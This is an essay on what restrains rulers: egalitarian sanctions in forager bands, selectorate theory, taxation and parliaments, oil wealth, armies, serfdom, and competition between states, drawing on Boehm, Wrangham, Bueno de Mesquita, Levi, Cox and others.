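Some rulers give up power. George Washington resigned as commander of the American army in 1783, when he was the most powerful man in the country, and in 1796 he announced that he would not seek a third term as president. His character surely had something to do with it, but leaving was also safe. He had a large estate to return to, no rival was likely to imprison him, and his own vice-president, John Adams, won the election to succeed him. Leaving also made him more admired. But he kept another kind of concentrated power at Mount Vernon, where he held people in slavery, and he arranged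 to free those he owned only in his will.

A ruler who has had opponents killed can still leave office safely. The Roman dictator Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, yet he gave up his office in about 79 BC and died of natural causes the following year. Many of his enemies were dead, and his former soldiers still had good reason to protect him after he left office, because he had settled them on confiscated land that they would have lost if his opponents had returned to power.

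Modern rulers more often rely on a promise from the next ruler to protect them. Boris Yeltsin resigned as president of Russia on the last day of 1999. Vladimir Putin signed a decree that day giving him immunity from prosecution, and Yeltsin lived undisturbed until his death in 2007. Nursultan Nazarbayev left the presidency of Kazakhstan in 2019 after nearly thirty years, but kept the chairmanship of its security council for life. His chosen successor took that post from him during unrest in January 2022, and a few months later the authorities arrested his nephew.

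Retirement is most dangerous for the rulers whom their subjects most need to be rid of. A ruler who has destroyed the courts and the rival parties has left no one who could make his successor keep a promise to him. He may reasonably decide to stay, even if he is tired of power and wishes nobody further harm.

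## How did small societies without states restrain would-be rulers?

Mao could break his critics one at a time, but a man who tried to rule a small band of hunter-gatherers was more likely to face the whole band at once. Anthropologists have described many such bands, which had no courts, police or elections. In most of them, nobody could give another grown man an order and expect him to obey.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in his 1999 book *Hierarchy in the Forest* that people in these societies kept them egalitarian on purpose. Earlier scholars had mostly credited circumstances. For example, people who move camp several times a year can't carry much, so nobody becomes much richer than the rest. Boehm argued in a 1993 article, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, that nomadic life cannot be the general cause because settled farmers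 and herders can be egalitarian too. He thinks humans share with the African great apes a tendency to form hierarchies in which the strong dominate and the weak submit, but that people also hate being dominated and the weak can agree to resist together. Boehm calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

If he is right, we can infer little from a band's equality about how much its members would like to rule. The Arapaho of North America expected their chiefs to be strong in dealings with whites but humble at home. The chiefs hated having to be humble, but they behaved well because their people kept them in check.

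Bands still needed leaders, since a bad decision about where to move could leave everyone hungry. The Kutchin, hunters in northern North America, wanted a leader who was driven, generous and somewhat ruthless. Many bands reduced the risk of a leader taking control by letting gifted people give advice while the whole group discussed decisions until it agreed.

### From ridicule to killing

Control begins with gossip. People talk about who has been stingy or bossy, and learn whether others share their complaint before anyone has to confront the offender. Many people restrain themselves because everybody knows this goes on.

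The mildest open sanctions are a cool greeting and direct criticism. Ridicule hurts more. When a would-be chief among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, tried to persuade others to work for him, they openly showed their amusement. The !Kung of the Kalahari Desert may call a man who puts on airs "Big Chief". When some men among the Paliyans of India invoked the gods to strengthen their claim to lead in a crisis, the others mocked both the men and the gods.

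Followers can also disobey. The Arapaho let one chief keep his title after they had lost respect for him, but took no notice when he tried to assert himself. A hunting party of the Bihor in India ignored the lead of an influential shaman who knew little about hunting.

If that fails, the group can avoid the person. The anthropologist Jean Briggs experienced this while living as an adopted daughter among the Utku, an Inuit group in Canada. When visiting sportsmen ruined one of the group's two canoes and wanted to borrow the other, Briggs angrily told their guide that the Utku depended on it. The Utku feared displays of anger, and for months afterwards they stayed polite but hardly visited her. They relented after someone explained that she had been angry on their behalf. Boehm thinks part of her offence was political, because she had tried to make a decision for the whole group.

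Followers may leave an overbearing leader. Geronimo's Apache followers left him when his policies became almost suicidal, and the Batek of Malaysia moved away from belligerent men. The group may also expel the offender. The Aranda in Australia sent an older man away for several weeks for trying to usurp other people's ritual rights. Permanent expulsion is far more severe, especially in the Arctic, where a person alone would almost certainly die.

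These methods do not work on a man who frightens everyone, because whoever objects first may be killed. Groups sometimes killed such men. !Kung communities could agree to execute an extremely aggressive man, and several Arctic peoples killed repeat murderers. The group often chose one of the man's relatives to kill him, because his family might have taken revenge on an outsider. The Iliaura in Australia handed a quarrelsome man with a reputation for magic to another group's vengeance party.

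Peter Freuchen, who knew some of the men in an Arctic colony of outcasts, described a bully there who took one man's wife and taunted him, then took another man's wife and forbade him to speak to her. One of the husbands and another man eventually killed the bully. In Yudkowsky's evolutionary account, an ancestral chief uses power to collect wives. Such a chief would also have risked being killed.

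Boehm surveyed the literature on hundreds of societies, but he did not draw a representative sample. He used any source that described followers trying to control a leader, and also looked for small societies under a strong ruler. His cases show that people on several continents used these sanctions, and that the sanctions sometimes failed, but not how often they worked. In Greenland, a physically powerful shaman killed repeatedly while his neighbours merely treated him with great "respect", and Boehm acknowledges that the case bears on whether his theory is false. Reports of executions are also fairly few, perhaps because colonial governments stopped or deterred them. A visiting anthropologist can also easily miss a quiet snub.

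### Did executions make people tamer?

Killing bullies may have changed human nature as well as protecting their neighbours. The primatologist Wrangham (2021) develops this proposal, originally Boehm's, in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*. If groups regularly killed their most violent members, and a violent temper is partly hereditary, later generations would include fewer violent people. Wrangham argues that this reduced reactive aggression, the hot-tempered response to a threat or provocation. It need not have reduced planned violence, because executioners have to keep calm and choose their moment.

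On this hypothesis, executions also favoured people with a conscience. A group that can safely kill its strongest member can kill anyone, so a reputation for selfishness becomes dangerous. People who shared food and followed the rules would have survived more often than those who did not. Many people behave decently when nobody is watching, and this tendency could have evolved because it protected their ancestors from punishment, even if they now feel no fear of it.

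Fossils don't preserve temperament, so the evidence is indirect. Animals bred for tameness tend to change in other ways too. In *Group Selection in Every Way Except Using the Words*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson mentions silver foxes, which became tame within a few generations and acquired a set of other traits as by-products. Domesticated animals often have shorter faces and smaller teeth than their wild relatives, and modern humans differ from earlier humans in similar ways. Wrangham dates the first signs of this "self-domestication" to about 300,000 years ago, which allows at least 12,000 generations of selection.

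Wrangham also compares two closely related apes. Bonobo males are much less aggressive than chimpanzee males, and bonobos have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains. Selection against aggression in the wild seems able to produce the same traits that breeders produce on farms. However, the leading explanation for bonobos is that their ancestors had more food available because no gorillas lived on their side of the Congo River. That explanation does not involve executions, so the comparison supports the idea that humans became tamer much better than it supports Wrangham's explanation of why.

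Chimpanzees sometimes gang up and kill adults in their own group, but only humans appear able to organise the killing of a despot. Wrangham thinks this requires language, because conspirators must test each other's loyalty and agree on a plan before the victim can find allies. He doubts that better weapons were decisive, since people already had sophisticated spears 400,000 years ago and the earliest known arrows are less than 70,000 years old.

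Wrangham concedes that nobody knows how common executions were in the distant past. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a hereditary trait makes people violent, and that executions cause its carriers to leave fewer surviving children than other people by a proportion s. The odds that a person has the trait after t generations are then:

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 − s)ᵗ

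Suppose also that half the population starts with the trait. If s is 0.1 percent, only about six people in a million will have the trait after 12,000 generations. If s is 0.001 percent, 47 percent will still have it. Aggression depends on many genes and on upbringing, but executions could still have transformed human temperament or hardly affected it, depending on s.

No one has worked out formally when followers gain by killing a leader. A harsh leader who organises the defence of the camp may be worth keeping. Wrangham assumes that followers always benefit from killing a selfish leader if they can do it at low enough risk. Wilson objects that this account amounts to group selection, meaning that it relies on some groups doing better than others because of how their members behave. The objection has some force, since a man who stays in his hut during the ambush also benefits from the bully's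 death. Wrangham would reply that careful planning makes the killing so safe that the conspirators sacrifice very little.

Rival explanations of human tameness don't rely on executions. For instance, the same traits could have spread because women preferred calmer men. *By Reverence, Not Fear*, by Lenfesty and Morgan, connects the evolution of cooperation with prestige and religion. It appears in *Self-Domestication and Human Evolution*, a collection edited by Benítez-Burraco, Clay and Kempe (2020).

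### Who counts as a bully?

The coalition that can stop a tyrant can also persecute a harmless misfit. Wrangham notes that once killing carried little risk, a person might die for being a competitor or a bringer of bad luck. Boehm writes that even in the smallest band "the price of deviance can be assassination." Briggs lost her friends for months over a misunderstanding. In the Canadian Arctic, people blamed an old woman's sorcery for the death of a man who had rejected her, and killed her and her sons.

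Boehm generally leaves witchcraft killings out of his evidence because the killers seldom explain them in political terms. He observes that the victims are often stingy or unusually aggressive, so some of these killings may have restrained bullies without anyone intending it. But an accusation of witchcraft is almost impossible to disprove, and in a group without judges the accused has nobody to appeal to.

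Having no ruler spared people in bands from tyranny but did not keep them safe from violence. In *Homicide among the Gebusi of New Guinea* (1987), Knauft reports that the Gebusi had one of the highest homicide rates on record, and he found surprising similarities with violence in other highly egalitarian societies, including the !Kung and the Hadza. One reason, according to Boehm, is that nobody in such a group has the authority to end a heated quarrel, and would-be peacemakers have sometimes died trying.

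### How equal were foragers?

Boehm draws conclusions about prehistoric foragers from recent ones. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue that this is unreliable because recent foragers have long dealt with farmers and states. Farmers and states took over some of the richest river valleys and coasts. They may also have weakened foragers' own leaders, because a headman loses much of his importance when an outside official settles disputes and prevents wars.

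Scholars have often used the !Kung as a model for the Stone Age. In the 1920s, Tswana headmen backed by the state took control of !Kung territory. Early reports suggest that the !Kung had previously had hereditary male leaders, called the owners of the waterholes. An observer wrote in 1928 that a leader had considerable influence, but another found in the 1950s that leaders in one area could not force anybody to do anything. Some of the equality that later anthropologists admired may therefore have been a result of conquest.

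Singh and Glowacki also review evidence from 34 regions and find that people without agriculture often lived in large, settled or unequal communities, some with inherited ranks. Such societies tend to appear where food is plentiful, concentrated and predictable, as on a productive coast. Since people were already using coasts intensively about 120,000 years ago, Singh and Glowacki infer that some of them probably had hierarchies too. This inference from the environment is weaker than direct evidence of chiefs, and it is little help in judging the period around 300,000 years ago, when Wrangham thinks self-domestication began. Still, if powerful men often survived and passed on their rank, executions cannot have been as reliable in the later period as his hypothesis requires.

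Other foragers may have changed their politics with the seasons. Wengrow and Graeber propose in *Farewell to the Childhood of Man* (2015) that Ice Age hunter-gatherers deliberately alternated between hierarchy and equality, which would explain why archaeologists find grand burials in societies they expected to be egalitarian. If so, some groups could give a leader authority for part of the year and then take it back.

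The anthropologists Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes and Christopher von Rueden argue that an egalitarian society is not the same as an equal one. Boehm largely agrees, saying that foragers want freedom from other people's authority more than identical shares of everything. That freedom belonged mainly to men who headed households. When a visiting scientist refused to believe that the Ona of Tierra del Fuego had no chiefs, a man named Kankoat told him politely that they had many, because all the men were captains and all the women were sailors. Husbands in many bands had considerable power over their wives, and the group seldom treated this as bullying that it ought to stop.

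Influence was unequal even among men. *Leadership in an Egalitarian Society* examined elected leaders among the Tsimane', who forage and farm in Bolivia, and found that they were physically strong and had more relatives and exchange partners than other people. None of this refutes Boehm's account of the sanctions, but it does mean that the sanctions limited domination only in some groups and for some people, and that they don't prove that human societies were originally equal.

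### What made restraint cheap

Where the sanctions worked, followers could impose them with little effort or risk. A typical band had thirty to fifty members, only about six of them adult hunters. A man who wanted to dominate the others had to start in front of people who saw him every day and could discuss his behavior long before he became dangerous.

Foragers could also weaken a would-be ruler by leaving the band. Most had relatives or trading partners in other bands, but leaving was easier for some than for others because few bands were willing to take in a newcomer.

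Physical strength protected a human bully less than it protects a chimpanzee, because other people had weapons. Every Hadza man, for example, owned weapons that could kill large game, and he could use them to ambush a bully or kill him in his sleep. A bully without bodyguards was vulnerable to such attacks because he had to sleep among the people he threatened.

A would-be ruler among nomadic foragers could not easily hire bodyguards, because he had little to offer them. Foragers stored hardly any food and shared the meat of large animals, so a leader did not control what others needed to live. That changes when people settle beside a rich fishery or keep a year's grain in one place. A man who controls the store can feed guards to protect him at night, and anyone who wants to leave has to abandon the food.

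## When does depending on other people restrain a ruler?

A man who feeds guards from his grain store is safe from the rest of the camp but has to fear the guards. David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt could drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, yet had to win over his own soldiers, because nobody else could make them obey. A larger government also needs clerks, tax collectors and people with something to tax, and all of them can refuse to cooperate. In February 1917 the soldiers of Petrograd stopped shooting at the crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within a week.

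*Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) uses the judgments of about a thousand experts to describe who supported some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. It counts a group as a supporter only if the regime would be substantially more likely to fall without that group's support. In France early in 1789, the most important supporting group was the aristocracy. Autocracies have smaller support coalitions than democracies on average, but their size varies a good deal and grew during the twentieth century. Since every ruler depends on somebody, dependence alone can't explain why some rulers treat people better than others do.

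### Buying support

Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain the difference by the number of people a ruler has to please. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, use "selectorate" for everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group within it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) give examples. In a one-party state, the selectorate is the party's members and the winning coalition is its central committee. In a democracy, the selectorate is all adult citizens and the winning coalition is a majority or plurality of the voters.

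A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and padded contracts, which go only to people he chooses. He can also provide public goods, such as honest courts or national defence, which benefit everyone. Suppose he has 1,000 units to spend, either on equal payments to a winning coalition of W people or on a public good worth 1 unit to each resident. Each supporter's payment would be:

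payment = 1,000 / W

| Winning coalition | Payment to each supporter | Value of the public good to each supporter | What supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 | Payments |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | The public good |

The ruler in the bottom row doesn't have to care about his people more than the ruler in the top row does. In a country of a million people, the public good is worth a million units to the residents, but a ruler with ten supporters still won't provide it, because those ten would get only ten units in total.

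Most policies mix public and private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe African governments that bought farmers' crops below the world price and then offered cheap fertiliser, seed and loans. A fair price would have helped every farmer, but the governments could reserve the subsidies for their friends.

The size of the selectorate matters too, because it determines how easily a ruler can replace his supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, give a mathematical version, which is simpler if the ruler offers only payments and supporters value them in proportion to their size. Each loyal supporter receives z every year, and counts a payment next year as worth a fraction δ of the same payment now. A challenger can offer to spend the whole 1,000 on his backers in his first year. After that he will keep the people he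 likes best, and with S people in the selectorate, each backer has only a W/S chance of staying in the coalition. The ruler survives if loyalty is worth at least as much as defection:

z/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000/W + (W/S) × δz/(1 − δ)

The least he can spend on the whole coalition each year is therefore:

Wz = 1,000 × (1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

If δ is 0.9, a dictator who needs the support of ten generals out of twelve must pay them 400 in total and keeps 600. A dictator who needs ten people out of a party of 10,000 pays 100 and keeps 900, because thousands of other party members would take a supporter's place. An autocrat can therefore gain by letting many people join the ruling party.

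### What the theory takes for granted

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that all members of the selectorate have the same tastes and count equally, so a general with a tank division has no more weight than a party secretary. They also assume that rulers want above all to stay in office. The second assumption leaves out rulers like Washington, but it makes the theory useful for judging whether a check would restrain even a wholly selfish ruler.

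The main prediction of selectorate theory may not follow from its assumptions. *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* (Arena and Nicoletti, 2014) argues that rulers with large coalitions will not necessarily provide public goods, though they may be more likely to provide club goods. A club good benefits a whole group but excludes others, as when a government builds hospitals only in the regions that voted for it. A ruler who needs the support of half the population might treat that half well and neglect or rob the rest.

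*Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* argues that only a small group of insiders can counterbalance a dictator, because a large group struggles to agree. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 model, supporters never have to organise, because the ruler falls as soon as one member of his coalition backs the challenger. In reality, supporters usually do have to organise. Ten thousand party members may be indispensable together and still accept whatever the ruler gives them, because each expects the others to stay loyal.

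Dependence can also make a ruler more dangerous to the people he depends on. According to *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022), rulers who mainly fear a popular revolt tend to widen their coalitions, while those who mainly fear a coup tend to purge them. Illness puts a ruler in more danger, because supporters who think he is dying start looking for someone else to reward them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that estimates of these risks predicted changes in institutions at least as well as actual revolts and coups did.

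### Do larger coalitions bring better government?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tested their theory across many countries in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Most countries with large winning coalitions are democracies, so the researchers had to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of other features of democracy, such as a free press. Clarke and Stone's *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) showed that the 2003 tests had not done this. An ordinary regression that includes both coalition size and a democracy score attributes the overlap between them to neither. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had replaced the democracy score with only the part of it that coalition size could not predict. Their regression therefore attributed all of the overlap to coalition size, exactly as if they had left democracy out.

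Clarke and Stone repeated the analysis with the actual democracy scores. Of 70 reported effects, 28 were no longer statistically significant, and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The book had claimed that people live almost 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, more than four times the corrected estimate. After the correction, larger coalitions were associated with lower government spending rather than higher. The measures were also crude, with only five possible values for the winning coalition and three for the selectorate.

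Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), accepting the criticism of their method and running new tests without that method. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more than the other aspects of democracy. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduced a better measure, which generally predicted government policy better than eight standard measures of regime type, even among autocracies alone.

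The theory's own inventors ran these favourable tests, and researchers still have trouble counting the people whose support a ruler needs. Knutsen and colleagues found that an autocracy's formal institutions are a poor guide to the size of its coalition. Coalition size plausibly makes some difference, but any particular estimate of how much deserves little trust.

Comparing districts within one country avoids part of the problem, because they all have the same president and national laws. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that districts with small winning coalitions received more maize vouchers and road building, while districts with large coalitions received better access to health care and more electricity for homes. This fits the theory, though a power line that serves only one district looks rather like a club good.

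### Taxes and consent

Rulers also need taxpayers, most of whom are not in the winning coalition. Margaret Levi argues in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that collecting taxes entirely by force is expensive, so rulers seek what she calls quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to pay but the state punishes those who don't. People pay more readily if they think that the government keeps its promises and that their neighbours are paying too. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) applies the same idea to army enlistment.

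A ruler who needs taxes may therefore have to offer something in return. Levi argued that English monarchs had less bargaining power than French ones and had to make concessions that French kings avoided. According to the political scientist Tore Wig's summary of a book on early democracy, David Stasavage argues more broadly that rulers on every continent sought consent when they needed soldiers and taxes, could not easily see how much people produced, and governed small places that people could leave. Chinese emperors had officials who could assess and tax the harvest, so they had less need to seek consent.

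Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, thinks that medieval English kings summoned Parliament from a position of strength, almost the reverse of the usual story that they did so because they were weak. They ordered the great nobles to come and punished those who stayed away without permission. They also ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind the people at home, so that nobody could later refuse a tax by saying he had not agreed to it. The University of Oxford's *Power over the most Powerful*, which summarises her work, states that these kings probably had more power over their subjects than any others in Europe.

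On her account, the kings' strength helped create the opposition to them. The crown could make even the greatest nobles pay taxes, which gave them a common grievance and a reason to keep attending parliament, where they could act on it. King John's enormous demands led to Magna Carta in 1215. Where nobles escaped taxation, they had little reason to defend a parliament. In France, towns and nobles bargained hard, but they did so locally, and no parliament came to govern the whole country.

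This argument changes the order of events more than it refutes Levi. Boucoyannis accepts that subjects could win further rights by bargaining once Parliament was established. The king had always needed his subjects' money, but this need restrained him much more after he had brought the people who paid together in Parliament.

Cox, Dincecco and Onorato examined why European rulers invited townspeople to join their councils of nobles when rulers elsewhere in Eurasia did not. They found that towns gained representation only where they had communes, the self-governing associations through which townspeople could act together. Rich merchants without a commune still had wealth that a king wanted to tax, but he could deal with them one at a time.

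A ruler's need for money was not enough on its own to produce representative government. Dincecco and Wang (2017), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development over the Long Run*, point out that wars were very common and cost money in both China and Europe, yet representative government flourished only in Europe. Stasavage (2010) argues that slow and costly communication kept strong assemblies from spreading everywhere in Europe, since members who lived weeks apart could rarely meet to check how a king spent their money. *The Ecclesiastical Roots of Representation and Consent* (2018) traces representation and consent to the medieval Church, from which lay rulers borrowed them, rather than to the need for money.

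### Oil

If the need for taxes restrains rulers, those who can get money elsewhere should behave worse. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 model, a free press and freedom to meet make people more productive but also make it easier to organise a revolt. Suppose that suppressing these freedoms would cost a government 30 percent of its tax revenue. A ruler who lives on 100 units of tax would lose 30. One who gets 90 from oil and 10 from tax would lose only 3, and may accept that loss to reduce the risk of a revolt.

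Their statistical tests support the model. Among governments facing a threat of revolution, those without such income tended to provide more public goods and become more democratic, while those with it tended to provide fewer and become more autocratic. Foreign aid had the same effect as oil, which suggests that the effect depends on where the money comes from.

The political scientist Michael Ross has made the best-known case that oil favours autocracy. In *The perennial alignment problem*, Freestone worries that AI could, like oil, free rulers from needing their subjects, and cites Ross's finding that oil-producing states are 50 percent more likely to have autocratic rulers. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because some of these states, such as Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, were already monarchies when companies found oil there.

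In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this weakness by following countries over long periods and asking whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. On the whole, the countries did not, and in some of the tests they became more democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that foreign companies had taken much of the profit from oil until governments seized control of it in the 1970s. They found that oil did seem to hinder democracy after that change.

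Their reply makes sense, since money that goes to shareholders in London doesn't make a ruler less dependent on his taxpayers. But it leaves a shorter period to study, when oil producers differed from other countries in many ways besides oil. Oil probably helps autocrats resist pressure to give up power, but the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is weaker. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

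Even a ruler funded by oil depends on the workers who produce it. In Iran, a strike by a few tens of thousands of oil workers in late 1978 nearly stopped exports, and the shah fled the country in January 1979. The workers were a tiny part of the population, but they knew each other and the shah could not quickly replace them.

### Soldiers and the vote

Armies should be a better test than oil, because soldiers are both necessary and armed. Freestone cites Aristotle's observation that the ordinary men who rowed Athens's warships gained political power because the city could not defend itself without them. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the Athenians began their democratic reforms about 25 years before they built the great fleet. Athens also needed the slaves at Laurion, who mined the silver that paid for much of the fleet, but only the rowers could meet in the assembly and vote.

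Britain gives the argument some support. About two in five adult men could not vote before the First World War, but the government conscripted them from 1916. In February 1918, with the war still going on, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to women over 30 who met a property qualification. Politicians would have struggled to tell returning soldiers that they were unfit to vote. But the army had also depended on the women who made shells, and many of them did not get the vote because they were under 30.

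Other countries raised huge armies and conceded much less. Some thirty million people served in the Soviet forces during the Second World War, and they still could not vote Stalin out afterwards. More than a million black Americans served in the same war, yet many of those who went home to the South could not vote until 1965. Governments can reward soldiers with land, pensions or medals instead of the vote, and officers can keep them from organising. Armies also send soldiers home after a war, just when they might ask for concessions.

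### When rulers need people and force them anyway

Forced labour is the greatest difficulty for the idea that dependence restrains the powerful. Slave owners and lords of serfs depended on their workers for almost everything they had. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour can cause slavery and serfdom, because landowners gain most from forcing people to work when free workers could demand high wages.

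Suppose a lord needs 100 workers. Free workers would cost him 10 units each, or 1,000 in total, while serfs cost 4 each to feed and 2 each to guard, or 600 in total. Then a plague kills half the population, and free workers can ask for 15. Serfs still cost 600, so the lord now saves 900 by using force, up from 400. He needs his workers more than before, which gives him a stronger reason to keep them as serfs.

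The result changes if the serfs can resist. If they can hide on a neighbour's land or collectively refuse to work, guarding them might cost 12 each instead of 2. The serfs would then cost 1,600, and the lord would do better to pay wages of 1,500.

Something like this seems to have happened after the Black Death. In 1351 English landowners passed a law to hold wages at their old level, but many of them hired each other's runaway serfs, and serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500. In much of eastern Europe, where towns were weaker, lords tightened serfdom over the following centuries. A Russian law of 1649 let lords recover runaways no matter how long ago they had fled.

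A ruler's need for people restrains him only if they can refuse together and their refusal would harm him more than he is willing to accept. Slave owners understood this, and many southern states in America forbade anyone to teach slaves to read, required slaves to carry passes when they travelled, and restricted their meetings. To enforce these rules, the planters relied on patrols of white men, many of whom owned no slaves. The planters had to keep these men willing to serve, since they had guns and most could vote.

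In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, about half a million enslaved people outnumbered the whites by more than ten to one. The planters had depended on slave labor for a century without treating the slaves any better for it. In August 1791 the slaves rose together and burned the plantations. Two years later, French commissioners needed soldiers to hold the colony against Spain and Britain. The rebels were the only large force they could recruit, so the commissioners declared the slaves free.

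## Does competition between rulers and states limit abuse?

Competition between empires helped the slaves of Saint-Domingue gain legal freedom, because Spain was already recruiting rebel soldiers when the French commissioners made a better offer. Most rulers have rivals. A ruler's subjects may be able to leave for another ruler's land. A neighbouring state may conquer the ruler's territory, or grow so much richer that the ruler has to copy it. Powerful people at home may block the ruler because none of them wants anyone else to have everything. Rivals seldom act for the subjects' sake, so competition protects ordinary people only when mistreating them also weakens the ruler.

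### When subjects can leave

In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), Carneiro asked why villages came under common governments in some places and stayed independent in others. Villages in the Amazon basin often fought, mostly to take revenge, gain prestige or capture women. But even in the more crowded areas, villages were 10 or 15 miles apart, with good forest all around. A defeated village could move far away and farm about as well as before, so the winners could not force it to pay tribute.

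On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in narrow valleys with mountains behind them, the sea in front and desert on both sides. Once they had filled the valleys, villages began to fight over land, and the losers had nowhere to go. A defeated village that wanted to keep its fields had to pay the winner tribute or accept its rule. Successful villages became chiefdoms, which conquered each other until a single ruler held the whole valley. Carneiro calls land surrounded by natural barriers circumscribed, and he points out that early states also arose in the circumscribed valleys of the Nile, the Indus and the Tigris and Euphrates. He admits that he inferred much of the Peruvian story.

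Mayoral and Olsson (2024) tested a version of this theory on ancient Egypt in *Floods, droughts, and environmental circumscription in early state development*. Most Egyptians farmed the banks of the Nile, where the pharaoh could tax them. The dry land on either side supported only herders and hunters, though more of them when the rains were good. In wetter periods, farmers should therefore have found it easier to leave or to resist heavy taxes, and the pharaoh should have had less revenue and a weaker hold on power.

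The researchers estimated past rainfall from the chemistry of stalagmites. They used a cave near Jerusalem to estimate winter rain in the lands around Egypt, and a cave in Oman to estimate the monsoon, which also falls on Ethiopia and causes the Nile floods. The two hardly vary together, which makes it easier to separate their effects. For each of 308 five-year periods between 2686 and 1140 BCE, the researchers recorded whether Egypt kept the same ruler, changed rulers or had no central government.

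Pharaohs were safest when the Nile flooded moderately and the surrounding land was dry. In the main model, one extra point on a ten-point index of rain outside the valley multiplied the odds of a less stable outcome ten years later by about:

e^0.224 ≈ 1.25

This estimate is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, but the link was clearer in most tests that counted only changes of dynasty and the collapse of central rule. The territory under Egyptian control also tended to grow more slowly after wet periods. When the Nile floods were extremely high or low, rain elsewhere made no detectable difference, probably because a ruined harvest was enough by itself to cause trouble.

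Mayoral and Olsson describe these results as associations, since the history of one country can't easily establish causes. Good rains might also have strengthened the herders who raided Egypt. Lankester (2021), in *Egypt*, suggests that the elite likely also kept control because officials could easily see how much farmers produced. Nobody has records of how heavily the pharaohs taxed from one decade to the next, so the study shows that rulers were less secure when people could leave, but it doesn't show that those rulers treated people better.

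A ruler who is losing people can stop them from leaving. About three million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and the government responded by building the Berlin Wall. Other rulers are glad to see their critics go. In 1980 Fidel Castro let about 125,000 Cubans leave through the port of Mariel, which left him with fewer discontented subjects. The ability to leave protects those who stay only if the ruler needs the people who might leave, cannot easily stop them, and a neighbouring country will take them in.

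### Europe's many rulers

Medieval and early modern Europe seems to have met these conditions better than most places. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe benefited because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire, which at its height ruled roughly four in five Europeans. The economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasises how Europe's division helped thinkers. A king could drive a writer abroad, but he could rarely persuade every neighbouring government to silence him. Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant, moved to Rotterdam in 1681 and published books there that he could not safely have published in France.

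For merchants, the number of rulers mattered less than where they ruled. Cox (2017), in *Political Institutions, Economic Liberty, and the Great Divergence*, explains this with a simple model. Let c₁ be the cost of moving a load by the cheapest route, and c₂ the cost by the best route that some other ruler controls. If the other ruler charges nothing, the most the first can charge without losing the merchant is:

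toll = c₂ − c₁

If a ruler controls a trade route that costs 10 to use, and the best alternative costs 14, he can charge a toll of up to 4. If he seizes the second route and the next best one costs 25, he can charge up to 15. Competition therefore keeps his toll low, but it also gives him a reason to conquer his competitors.

Something similar happened to the fairs of Champagne, the main European market for cloth, furs and spices in the thirteenth century. Late in the century the counts of Savoy tightened their control of the Alpine passes, the king of France annexed Champagne, and both raised their tolls. Merchants from Venice and Genoa improved their ships and began to sail to Bruges instead. The count of Savoy cut his tolls in 1295 and again in 1300, but the sea route kept improving and the fairs had practically ended by 1350.

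Having many rulers made abuse worse where they controlled different stretches of the same route. The barons along the Rhine each charged the same boats. If ten barons take 2 each, a merchant pays 20, while a single ruler of the whole river might stop at 15 to avoid driving trade away. Each baron has less reason to stop, because most of the tolls lost when he drives trade away would have gone to the others.

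Even a merchant who can choose his route is not safe from a prince who needs money for a war. The merchant cannot move his warehouses or unpaid debts overnight, and the prince may take everything now despite the harm to future trade. Cox argues that merchants therefore wanted votes in parliament as well as the ability to leave. English towns set most local tolls, and merchants could avoid towns that charged too much. Parliament had to approve new taxes. English tolls were usually below 1 percent of a good's price, compared with about 5 percent on Ottoman caravan routes.

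Cox examined whether nearby cities grew at the same time, as trading partners should, because no one can add up all the tolls and regulations of medieval Eurasia. He used population estimates for 1,033 cities between 600 and 1800. In western Europe, he found almost no link between the growth of nearby cities before 1100, but a strong one after 1200, as parliaments and self-governing towns spread. When a western European kingdom acquired a parliament, its cities became about 50 percent more responsive to growth in the cities around them. Cities under princes without parliaments also responded to growth in nearby parliamentary cities, which suggests that their princes had to offer merchants similar terms.

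City populations measured a century apart are a rough indicator of trade and an even rougher one of how rulers behaved. They give no information about peasants, who could seldom move as freely as merchants. A united empire was also not always worse for trade. The first Ming emperor of China banned sea travel, which no European king could have done across a whole continent, but China generally had low transit taxes.

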